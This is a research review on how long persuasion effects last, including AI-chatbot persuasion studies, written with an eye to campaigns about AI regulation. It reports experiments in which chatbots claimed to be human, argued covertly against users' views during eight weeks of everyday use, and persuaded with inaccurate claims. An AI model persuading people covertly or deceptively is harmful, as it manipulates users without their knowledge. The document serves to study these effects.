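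The megastudy's abstract reports no follow-up wave, so its effects of 1 to 4 points are evidence only of initial change. A follow-up would also have had too few people to measure retention reliably. If half of each effect remained, the differences would be 0.5 to 2 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the sample-size formula used above for repeated messages requires about 2,450 people per group to detect a 2-point difference and about 39,000 to detect a half-point difference. Splitting 13,544 people evenly between ten messages and a control group gives about 1,230 per group before dropout. Asking for people's views beforehand would reduce the sample needed, but not by enough for the weaker messages.

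Messages also tend to change beliefs about climate change more than what people want done about it. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, researchers told some participants how many climate scientists believe that climate change is happening and that humans cause it. These participants became more likely to believe both things, but not more likely to think that policy action was warranted or to donate real money. The researchers surveyed people again six months later, a much longer wait than in most experiments, but the results were statistically inconclusive, so they don't show whether the change in beliefs lasted.

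A test on climate sceptics shows a similar gap. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (2025) reports an experiment that assigned 1,000 sceptics to read one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or one of two unrelated articles, with 935 included in the analysis. The climate articles raised belief in the urgency of climate change by 0.230 standard deviations, but an index giving equal weight to beliefs, policy support, personal action and donations rose by only 0.072. If that index is a simple average of the four effects, the three components other than beliefs rose by only about 0.02 on average.

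The science coverage that Nyhan and colleagues used did raise support for government action, so beliefs and policy views can move together. This may be because participants read news articles rather than a single fact about scientists' opinions. But the articles shown to sceptics were also real news, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### When the latest argument wins

When both sides make their case, the order of the arguments can matter as much as their strength. Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested this in two experiments published in 2010. One was the urban growth study described above, in which most people's opinions had drifted back after 21 days. The other was about the Patriot Act, which expanded the US government's surveillance powers after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Participants read statements that the law helps to stop terrorists or that it threatens civil liberties.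 About ten days later, many read statements from the other side.

When people read both sides at the same time, the arguments roughly cancelled out. When they read them days or weeks apart, most people's opinions followed whichever argument they had read last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

Suppose, for example, that an article arguing for AI regulation raises support by 10 points, an article arguing against it lowers support by 10 points, and both effects halve every ten days.

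| Order of the articles | Effect right after the last article (points) | Effect ten days later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the same day | 0 | 0 |
| For regulation, then against it ten days later | 5 − 10 = −5 | −2.5 |
| Against regulation, then for it ten days later | −5 + 10 = +5 | +2.5 |

The two sides have equally good arguments in every row, and people read each article once. The side that goes last still ends up 5 points ahead. This advantage shrinks over time, so going last helps most just before a vote. If effects level off at half their original size, as they seemed to in the op-ed experiment, the two articles would eventually cancel out again.

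In the Patriot Act experiment, Chong and Druckman asked some participants to rate how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law. They asked others to rate how dynamic the wording was, a task that gives people little reason to form an opinion. The first group tended to stick with the view they formed first and gave later arguments less weight. The second group was much more likely to follow the most recent argument.

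In the example above, suppose people who think hard about the first article keep 9 of their 10 points after ten days and then discount the rebuttal, so it moves them only 5 points. They end up 4 points more in favour of regulation instead of 5 points less. The articles appear in the same order as in the second row of the table, but the net shift is now towards the first side.

This result probably helps explain why retention can differ so much between survey experiments. Margalit and Raviv's workers, for example, had to explain which comment persuaded them, which may have made them more resistant than most people to anything they read in the following days.

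In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman also examined how the timing and repetition of opposing arguments affect their success. They found that the best way to answer an opponent depends on the audience. People motivated to form strong opinions from the first argument tend to defend those opinions later, at least under some conditions. Reaching these people early gives a campaign an advantage, but they may not make up most of the public.

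### How much a rebuttal removes

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an experiment with 2,167 people that measured only what they thought scientists believe. Some read that scientists agree on human-caused climate change, some read misinformation claiming that they do not, and some read both. The table shows how much each group's estimate of scientific agreement changed, relative to the change in a group that read neither message.

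| | No misinformation (points) | Misinformation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No consensus message | 0 | −9 |
| Consensus message | about +20 | about 0 |

People who read both the consensus message and the misinformation ended up roughly where they started, and the researchers conclude that the misinformation neutralised the message. But the message still had an effect, because people who read only the misinformation ended up 9 points below their starting point. Those who read both were therefore about 9 points higher than they would have been without the message, which is about 45% of its original 20-point effect.

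The table also shows that the misinformation lowered estimates more among people who had just learned about the consensus, by about 20 points instead of 9, perhaps because their estimates started higher. If the effects of the two messages had simply added up, people who read both would have finished at +11.

The researchers also tested warning people in advance that politically motivated groups try to mislead the public about the consensus. A brief warning preserved about a third of the 20-point gain, and a more detailed one preserved about two thirds. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. The researchers could not measure how quickly this protection fades because the whole experiment took place in one session.

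*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) reports five experiments on how long warnings protect people against misinformation. In the first, participants read a warning and then saw a misleading petition about climate science immediately, about 10 days later or about 30 days later. The researchers expected the protection to last for 10 days but not for 30. Across the five experiments, they found that written and video warnings could still work after a month, and that reminders designed to refresh people's memory could strengthen a fading effect.

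AI campaigns should be careful about copying these warnings. The climate petition was misleading, whereas many people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction have serious arguments and are not trying to mislead anyone. It would be fairer to describe the best objection and answer it in the original article. That might also protect the article's effect, but the climate experiments did not test this approach because their warnings were about deception.

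### Both groups hear the other side

This suggests that people may retain less of an attitude shift on a disputed issue than in an experiment that shows them no opposing arguments. An AI article that keeps half its effect after ten days without opposing messages might keep much less after a well-funded campaign against it.

However, both groups in a follow-up experiment hear competing arguments between surveys, so any retention figure already includes the ordinary amount of opposition at the time of the study. If a rebuttal lowers support by the same number of points in both groups, the difference between them, and therefore retention, does not change. Retention falls only if the rebuttal has a larger effect on people who read the original article, as the misinformation did in the consensus experiment.

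In the invented example, an article about AI raises support for regulation by 10 points at first, and 4 of those points remain after 30 days. Suppose a researcher also shows a rebuttal to a random half of each group shortly before the last survey.

| Average support after 30 days | No rebuttal | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 54 | 49 |
| Control group | 50 | 47 |

The rebuttal cuts the article's effect from 4 points to 2, and retention from 40% to 20%. Whether the article was worth publishing depends on why the rebuttal appeared. If opponents would have published the rebuttal anyway, the article raised support from 47 to 49. If they published it only because the article provoked them, support would have stayed at 50 without the article, so publishing the article lowered support by a point.

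An experiment with these four groups would test an AI message better than one that only adds a month's delay. It would cost more, because the researcher has to compare two effects that may each be only a few points. It also couldn't show how opponents would react to a real campaign. Researchers would have to judge that from how companies and politicians have responded to earlier campaigns.

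## Conversations with chatbots: what remained after weeks and months

Several research teams have had chatbots argue with people about politics, usually on topics other than AI, such as immigration or an election, and then surveyed the same people again. These studies supply the largest recent set of follow-up data, with delays of up to ten months. The op-ed experiment ended on day 30, so it could not show whether the remaining half of its effect would last. Some of the chatbot studies ran long enough to suggest whether such effects last.

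### The first five weeks

The largest study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A chatbot tried to persuade each person in the treatment group to accept a set position, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. In the first experiment, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o initially moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36% of the effect remained for participants' first chat and 42% for their second, roughly 4 points in each case.

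Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found higher retention after a slightly longer delay. They randomly assigned 5,198 people to chat with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about immigration, watch a three-minute immigration video or watch an unrelated video. The chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. In the immigration video, a teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. Five weeks later, 3,412 participants answered the same three policy questions again.

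| Message | Immediate effect (points on a five-point scale) | Effect after five weeks | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.363 | 0.206 | 57% |
| Video | 0.349 | 0.196 | 56% |

For the chatbot, the half-life formula gives

h = 35 × ln 2 / ln(0.363 / 0.206) = 35 × 0.693 / 0.567 ≈ 43 days

or about six weeks. This assumes constant proportional decay, which a single follow-up cannot test. The margin of error is also wide. If the errors in the two waves correlate at 0.5, retention could be anywhere from 42% to 72%, and the half-life anywhere from four to ten and a half weeks. As in Baum and colleagues' experiments, the immediate effect also seems to include people who never came back.

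Chen and colleagues had half of the chatbots claim to be human and the other half say they were AI. This made no detectable difference, either at first or after five weeks.

A third study with a follow-up at about this delay concerned the 2024 US presidential election. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale after talking to the pro-Trump bot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris bot. More than a month later, 84% of participants returned for the follow-up.

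Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study, that roughly a third of the effect persisted. Lin and colleagues based that figure on changes within individuals, not on a comparison of the two groups. They looked at whether the people who had changed most right after the chat were still the ones who had changed most at follow-up, adjusting for their starting preference. The coefficient was 0.34, which they interpret as 34% retention.

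The trouble is that this method can find persistence where there was never any persuasion. Suppose that the chat changes nobody's mind, and that each answer is a fixed opinion plus a random wobble, so that any two of a person's three answers correlate at r = 0.9. The answer given after the chat still helps to predict the answer a month later, because it is a second reading of the same opinion. The expected coefficient is

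b = r / (1 + r) = 0.9 / 1.9 ≈ 0.47

and a researcher would report that 47% of a non-existent effect had lasted. Lin and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that it recovered the true retention, but in their simulations every change during the chat was real persuasion, with no wobble.

The researchers had a good reason to try another method, because comparing the groups at follow-up requires many participants and, in their simulations, often missed effects that had persisted. Still, it is the comparison that random assignment supports. By this measure, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, which was not significantly different from zero. Results for voting intentions were erratic. The pro-Harris bot's effect on intending to vote for Harris went from 3.06 percentage points to 2.97, a retention of 97%, while the pro-Trump bot's effect on intending to vote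 for Trump went from 2.22 to 0.04, a retention of 2%. It is hard to think of a reason for such a gap other than chance.

### Four months and longer

In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, Sheen (2025) followed American participants for 18 weeks and surveyed them more often than the other researchers did. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, argued that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. Participants could reply to it three times, while a control group wrote a paragraph about their own view. Of the 632 people in the first survey, 499 returned after one week, 449 after seven weeks and 350 after eighteen.

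The chatbot's effect relative to the control group was 0.42 standard deviations at first, 0.26 after a week (62% of the initial effect) and 0.14 after seven weeks (33%). The seven-week effect was not statistically significant. Sheen gives an effect of 0.13 for week 18, but the reported test statistic and group sizes imply about 0.18.

Retention in this study looks higher when measured in points on the nine-point scale than in standard deviations. Sheen's standard deviations measure the spread in how much people's answers changed, which grew from about 1.5 points at first to about 2.1 by week 18 as views drifted in both directions. Dividing by a growing number makes the effect appear to shrink faster than it did. People who talked to the chatbot had moved by about 0.57 points at first. After 18 weeks they were 0.32 points above their starting position and the control group was 0.04 below its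 own, a difference of 0.36. That would be a retention of around 60%, but the margin of error is about 0.5 points, so the effect could have vanished or not declined at all.

Sheen nevertheless concludes that the change persisted for 18 weeks, because those who had talked to the chatbot were still significantly above their own starting point. But their difference from the control group could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Sheen also reports that only arguments told as stories still worked after seven weeks. Only the change for stories was statistically significant, but it was nearly the same size as the others (0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 for the other three styles).

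*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest gap between conversation and follow-up. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had people discuss one of ten British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people, about 69% of those in the policy experiments, rated the same policies again. Their conversations had taken place five to ten months earlier, with a median of ten.

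| Persuader | Immediate effect (points out of 100) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The AI's effect was small but still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not detectable. Both immediate effects come from the conversations that people later re-rated, which avoids the mismatch in Chen and colleagues' figures. Return rates did not differ between people who had talked to AI and those who had talked to humans. The researchers had preregistered the original experiments but not the follow-up.

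The estimates are too uncertain to conclude that opinions changed by AI last longer than those changed by humans. Ignoring the small uncertainty in the immediate effects, the share of the effect that remained could be anywhere from 3% to 26% for the AI and from below zero to 26% for the human persuaders. The AI still left people 1.5 points further from their old view than humans did (interval 0.5 to 2.4), about a quarter of its original 5.6-point lead, but this may only reflect its much larger immediate effect.

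Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts this long is hard to explain as participants saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained, but a wish to please the researchers could still have inflated the initial 12.9-point effect and made retention look lower than it was.

The effect on behaviour was harder to detect later. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, people received a new £1 bonus, and neither effect was detectable. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so up to a third of it may have survived. The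 donation follow-up also required people to make a new decision, whereas the attitude surveys repeated an earlier question. Someone might still be convinced that the charity does good work but feel that they have already given.

### The decline slows down

The studies of political opinions do not fit a model in which effects lose a constant fraction per day. Under that model, a study with a long delay would imply about the same half-life as a study with a short one.

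| Study | Time since conversation | Retention | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheen | 1 week | 62% | 10 days |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36% to 42% | 20 to 24 days |
| Lin and colleagues | Over a month | 26%, not significant | about 2 weeks |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 57% | 43 days |
| Sheen | 7 weeks | 33%, not significant | 31 days |
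| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | 10 months (median) | 14% | about 15 weeks |

The implied half-life tends to grow with the delay, from ten days in the first week to around fifteen weeks at ten months. This is consistent with effects dropping quickly at first and then fading more and more slowly. Even with Chen and colleagues' half-life of 43 days, the longest in the table apart from the ten-month figure, less than 1% of an effect would remain after ten months. An initial effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about 0.1 points, but the effect measured at ten months was 1.9 points.

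A power curve of the kind Hill and colleagues used for television ads does better. The curve

R(t) = (1 + t)^−0.34

with t in days, passes through 14% at ten months. It gives 49% after a week and 31% after a month, which is a little below most of the figures in the table but much closer than any fixed half-life. It would put retention after six months at around 17%. It should not be taken as a law of persuasion, since the exponent comes from one uncertain figure and the studies differ in country, topic and model. An effect that falls to a low floor and stays there would fit about as well.

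Either way, forecasts for a vote many months away should not rely on a half-life measured in the first few weeks.

### Conspiracy beliefs

The most durable result in this literature concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those particular reasons, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%. The researchers surveyed participants in the first of their two experiments again after about ten days and two months, and report that the effect remained. If the effect had a half-life of 43 days, about 38% of it would be left after two months.

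*Science* later published an expression of concern about the study after the researchers found inconsistencies in their dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Meagan Phelan explains in a notice for the journal's publisher that the screening rules in the article differed from those in the analysis code, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment after screening and 1,346 in the second. Their corrected abstract still reports a reduction of about 20% that remained two months later, but doesn't give a retention percentage.

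The participants had all just said they believed the theory, so some of the fall in belief could be a return to their usual view. The comparison with the control group therefore matters at the follow-up as well as on the day of the conversation.

Even so, the result is probably not just an artefact, and there are plausible reasons for it to last. A conspiracy theory is a claim about facts, so someone who learns that their main evidence for it is false has lost a reason to believe it. Opinions on immigration or AI regulation also depend on values, which factual evidence can't refute.

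### Information, engagement, topic or measurement

The amount of information in a conversation clearly affects how persuasive it is at first. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and its effect fell by 4.2 points. In the Canadian and Polish elections, Lin and colleagues told some bots not to use facts, which cut their effect on candidate preference by roughly half or more. In *Just the Facts*, a study of conspiracy beliefs, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time, and only removing the evidence and arguments weakened the effect substantially.

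There is much less evidence that information slows the decline. Chen and colleagues' chatbot wrote a median of only 258 words per conversation, less than the other study's AI wrote in an average reply, yet its effect had the highest five-week retention in the table. The studies differ in too many ways for this to show that brevity helps, but it counts against the idea that people keep a larger share of an effect when they hear more facts. More points of the effect may still remain when people get more information, because the initial effect is larger.

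Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. A campaign could therefore get a strong initial result from a chatbot that makes things up. None of these follow-ups tested what happens to the effect when people later learn that the claims were false.

Sheen's preferred explanation for lasting change is that a conversation makes people engage actively with an argument and think harder about it. But Sheen had no group that read the same arguments without replying, so the thesis can't show whether the conversation mattered. In a second experiment, people who remembered their chat more vividly had changed their views more, while accurate memory of the argument made no difference. Vivid memory might help persuasion last, or people might remember a conversation more vividly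 if it changed their mind.

Chen and colleagues provide the best test of whether replying to a chatbot makes persuasion last longer, because they randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot or watch a video, then asked both groups the same questions after the same delay. The video's effect lasted as well as the chatbot's, even though watching it required no reply. Given the margins of error, the true retention rates could still differ by about 20 percentage points. The video was also unusually strong, since the researchers chose it for its large effect in earlier work. But if typing replies made persuasion much more durable, this experiment should have shown some sign of it.

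Conversation seems to increase the immediate effect in some settings. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word written message. For conspiracy beliefs, however, Costello and colleagues found that a single message worked about as well as a dialogue if the AI had tailored it to the person's own reasons. An AI campaign might therefore get much of the benefit of a chatbot by writing good answers to the objections people actually have.

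The topic probably matters too, though these studies can't isolate its effect. The effect on preferences between Harris and Trump may have faded quickly because participants heard about both candidates every day until the next survey. Lin and colleagues asked how closely people had followed the election news and found no clear sign that this changed how much of the effect lasted. But that analysis uses the same individual change scores as their 34% figure. A better test would compare retention across many issues within one experiment, and a study with 707 issues is a good place to start.

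At least some of the differences come from how the results were measured. The election experiment's figure is 34% or 26% depending on the method, and Sheen's week-18 figure is about 40% or 60% depending on the units. These gaps are as large as many of the gaps between studies, so it would be unwise to explain why Chen and colleagues found 57% and Hackenburg and colleagues found about 40% until someone has analysed both datasets in the same way.

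### Whether any of the issues was AI

None of these researchers names AI policy as a topic in their main results. Chen and colleagues followed up only on immigration. Their second experiment added transgender rights and the minimum wage but had no later survey. Sheen studied kidney markets and free trade. Lin and colleagues let Americans choose from 19 election issues, of which the closest to AI policy was cybersecurity and foreign interference in elections. Costello and colleagues had participants name their own conspiracy theories.

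The 707 issues that Hackenburg and colleagues studied may include some about AI, but the 36% to 42% retention they report is an average across issues. Their later study lists its ten British policy questions in a supplement and also reports one combined figure for the follow-up. Neither study separately estimates how long a change in support for regulating AI would last.

Kidney markets may be the closest substitute, because most people have never thought much about them and experts and the public tend to disagree. The same was largely true of AI regulation a few years ago. Now that candidates campaign on AI and people hear about it constantly, immigration might be the better comparison, which would make Chen and colleagues' figure of 57% remaining after five weeks more relevant. But that figure comes from one message on one policy, and the average across hundreds of issues was closer to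 40% after a month.

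## One survey conversation against eight weeks of ordinary use

Most of the chatbot studies above used forced exposure, meaning that researchers paid or required participants to take in the message. Outside a survey, people can ignore an argument or never come across it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, compared one survey-style conversation with eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use, on the same issue and with people from the same population. The single conversation moved opinions about ten times as much as the eight weeks of use.

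The issue was universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota first spent four weeks using a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

| Group | People | During the eight weeks | During the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
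| Covert | 1,422 | The chatbot briefly argued against the person's view of UBI when a related subject came up | A chat about autumn |
| Open | 632 | An ordinary chatbot | One openly persuasive chat against the person's view of UBI |
| Control | 1,106 | An ordinary chatbot | A chat about autumn |

In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about UBI just before the chat and again just after it. The covert effect compares the covert group's answers before the chat with those of the other two groups combined, since neither of those had yet heard any persuasion. The open effect compares the open group's answers after the chat with the control group's. People in the open group answered within minutes of hearing the argument, while some in the covert group had last heard it weeks earlier. About 81% of each group took the survey, so dropout probably doesn't explain the results.

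| Outcome (95% interval) | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three questions (SD) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.358 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| For or against $1,500 a month for every adult (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is so small that it's uncertain how many times larger the open effect was. The open conversation was about five times as effective if the covert effect was at the top of its interval, but that interval extends down to zero. The 21 points may also overstate how many votes would change, because Velez and colleagues counted neutral answers as votes against. A supporter who moved one step to "neither" therefore counted as a lost vote.

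Both effects measure movement away from a person's starting view. A campaign for AI regulation pushes everyone in the same direction, so the results for people who initially opposed UBI are probably more relevant. The open conversation moved them 0.22 SD towards UBI and the covert argument moved them 0.057 SD, a ratio of about four to one. With supporters, the chatbot argued against UBI, and the effects were 0.42 SD and 0.022 SD, a ratio of about 19 to one. The split was post hoc and the groups are smaller, but the difference between the ratios is a reason not to treat "tenfold" as a general conversion rate.

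### Taking the gap apart

The 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect, which averages over everyone assigned to a message whether or not it reached them. The researchers had expected the chatbot to raise UBI with nearly everyone in the covert group. After five weeks it had done so with only a third, so they added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the chatbot for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had met the subject. If the other 40% were unaffected, which seems reasonable because the chatbot never mentioned UBI to them, the effect per person reached is

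0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

That is still about a sixth of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues used a stricter definition of exposure, counting only people to whom the chatbot actually argued its assigned side. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who met this definition by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD per person reached (interval 0 to 0.136). On either definition, missing exposure explains at most a factor of two in the gap between the two effects.

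Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, found something similar with news. In two surveys, they told some Americans that Medicare, the public health programme for older people, would run short of money before the state pension system did. This raised the share who knew that fact by 15 and 22 percentage points. When the government then announced much the same thing, knowledge did not detectably rise in the public as a whole. It seemed to rise among people likely to have seen the coverage, but their beliefs about how much trouble Medicare was in did not clearly change. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into "receive" and "accept" steps, and in both of these experiments much of the effect was lost at the "accept" step.

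Delay probably explains another part of the gap. About 24% of people who took the final survey had a conversation in the preceding 24 hours in which UBI could naturally have come up. Among them, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD per person reached. Among people who had such a conversation in the preceding seven days, it was 0.059 SD, or 0.087 SD per person reached. The researchers could not randomize who had these conversations, so the recent group may differ in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if the effect fades within days.

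A newspaper experiment had a similar result. In *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects* (2013), Jerit, Barabas and Clifford randomly assigned 12,000 Florida voters to a laboratory or a field version of one test. The laboratory group read four local news stories and answered questions immediately. The field group received free Sunday papers at home containing the same stories, followed by a postal survey. The laboratory effects were about 3 percentage points larger on average. For example, the stories lowered approval of the governor by 9 points in the laboratory and had no detectable effect at home. The gap was clear for four outcomes, and for three of those it was smaller among people who returned the postal survey soonest.

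These figures allow a rough breakdown of the tenfold gap.

| Estimate | Effect (SD) | Times the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Covert argument, everyone assigned | 0.034 | |
| Covert argument, per person reached | 0.068 | 2.0 |
| The same, among people with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 | 2.1 |
| Open conversation, measured within minutes | 0.358 | 2.6 |

The three factors multiply to about ten and a half. The 0.14 has a margin of error of about 0.10, so the split between the last two factors could easily be quite different.

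Weaker messages probably account for much of the final factor. The chatbot's sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. When the covert chatbot argued its side to someone, it did so in an average of 2.7 conversations. At 54 words each, that is about 150 words in eight weeks, less than the open group read in one sitting. Weekly surveys found no sign that the effect was building up.

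Politeness may also account for some of the final factor. People in the open group were much more likely than those in the control group to say that the chatbot in the survey was trying to persuade them, and they had answered the same three questions minutes earlier. The experiment can't separate politeness from the effect of a longer argument.

Using the same population for both tests made the comparison much fairer. Before the main study, Velez and colleagues tested single conversations about UBI on 1,000 Prolific participants and found effects of 0.56 SD with one AI model and 0.82 SD with another. If they had compared the field result with those figures, the gap would have looked 16 to 24 times as large as the covert effect, and part of it would have come from differences between paid survey-takers and voters recruited by email.

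Nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the effect in the first was so small. That made sense for the covert group, but it meant that the open group wasn't followed up either. If the open conversation kept 36% to 57% of its effect, as other political chatbot conversations did after about a month, 0.13 to 0.20 SD would have remained.

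### The social media side experiment

A smaller test on the same platform does have follow-up waves. In July 2026, before the UBI study began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half of them, the chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. In a survey taken while the test was still running, the first group's attitudes were 0.168 SD more favourable. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, so retention was

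R(21) = 0.101 / 0.168 ≈ 60%

which implies a half-life of about 29 days under constant proportional decay. The published margins of error put retention anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%.

The researchers asked again in five later surveys. The table puts every wave on the same scale, where the initial effect is 0.173 SD.

| Time since the first survey | Effect (SD) | Retention |
|---|---|---|
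| 3 weeks | 0.101 | 58% |
| 5 weeks | 0.062 | 36% |
| 6 weeks | 0.067 | 39% |
| 7 weeks | 0.083 | 48% |
| 8 weeks | 0.060 | 35% |
| About 9 weeks | 0.027 | 16% |

Few persuasion experiments follow up with people this often, but six follow-ups still aren't enough to establish the shape of the decline. The effect seems to level off between weeks five and eight and then drop. However, a steady decline with a 29-day half-life would leave about 22% of the effect after nine weeks, which is also close to the final figure. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.08 SD, so the plateau and the later drop could both be noise.

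These percentages may overstate how much remains of an effect measured within minutes of a conversation. Some participants had talked to the chatbot several days before the first survey, so part of the effect had probably already faded by then. The researchers also did not preregister this test, and only 52% to 66% of participants answered each wave.

The average combines a larger shift in beliefs with a smaller one in policy views. Among people who heard the favourable case, agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.187 SD at first and was still down 0.105 SD after eight weeks. Their support for banning under-16s from social media fell by only 0.045 SD at first, and the change was never distinguishable from zero. The climate experiments described earlier often showed the same pattern.

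### What carries over to campaigns about AI risk

The covert chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of its conversations, but a campaign about AI risk argues openly, so it can buy exposure instead of waiting for the subject to come up. For example, Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, describes $8 million of advertising, including 60-second films, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants "common-sense safety standards" for AI. Of that, $1.2 million went on television, streaming and online ads in North Carolina, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026).

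The choice of channel can greatly change how many people a campaign reaches. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British AI safety group, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million. These figures overstate how many people heard the argument, since a view may last only a few seconds. Still, they suggest that a campaign has far more control over exposure than the covert chatbot had.

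Reaching more people would not fix a weak message. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute launched *Do not accept*, a campaign against the race to build superintelligence, with a film and a website. In rcc's Shortform (2026), the commenter rcc objects that the film calls superintelligence a threat to everything people love without explaining why, and leaves the argument to the website. Another commenter replies that many people already know the idea. If rcc is right, people who see only the film may get no more of an argument than the covert chatbot's users did.

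The open conversation's 0.36 SD does not carry over to ads either. The researchers paid people to take the survey it was part of, and those people rated the chat much less favourably than the control group rated theirs. Many would probably have left such a chat in ordinary life. Even with forced exposure, ads may have a smaller effect than the chat did. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice outside surveys at less than one percentage point. This is close to the covert chatbot's 1 point on the UBI question, even though ads are open about their aim. Voters may hold firmer views about candidates than about AI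 policy, so an ad about AI could have a somewhat larger effect.

The 0.034 SD effect is no better as a forecast. The researchers chose UBI partly because few politicians talk about it and it has some support in both parties. They expect smaller effects on more polarized issues, and AI may become one. On the other hand, an open campaign can make a complete argument at once, which the covert chatbot could not do without revealing that it was trying to persuade.

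In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, published a week before the UBI results, Tadepalli (2026) argues that persuasion in studies does not translate to the real world. The UBI experiment supports a narrower claim, that rare and brief arguments do little. It did not test a long, open argument that people come across in ordinary life and choose to follow, such as a sponsored video about AI risk. Researchers could test one with a design like that of the newspaper experiment. They could send a random half of a voter list a link to the video, without paying them to watch, and later survey both halves about AI regulation without mentioning the video.

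## From a survey effect to a campaign effect

Nobody seems to have run that kind of test on AI regulation, so a campaign has to estimate its effect from survey results. It can do this by multiplying four numbers:

campaign effect at time t = E × s × a × R(t)

E is the immediate effect in a survey experiment, s is the share of the public that the message reaches, and R(t) is retention after t days. The fourth factor, a, is the share of the survey effect that remains when people give the message ordinary attention, without being paid to watch or read it. The product is the average effect across the whole public, and it can be tiny even when the survey effect is large, because a small value for any of the other three factors shrinks it.

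### How much survives ordinary attention

Few experiments directly measure *a*, the share of a survey effect that remains in a real campaign, so Chen and colleagues asked experts to guess it. They described a survey experiment in which a video about immigration had raised support for a policy by 16 percentage points right after viewing. They then asked how much of this effect would remain in a real campaign, one day after someone saw the video as an unskippable YouTube ad. Of the 17 academics and campaign practitioners invited, 12 replied. Their median answer was 14% (2.2 points), and their answers ranged from 1% (0.16 points) to 60% (9.6 points).

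The experts' predictions therefore ranged from the ad doing almost nothing to it keeping more than half its effect. One field result roughly matches their median prediction. Among the people it reached, the covert chatbot in the eight-week UBI experiment had about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, though the two differed in more than attention.

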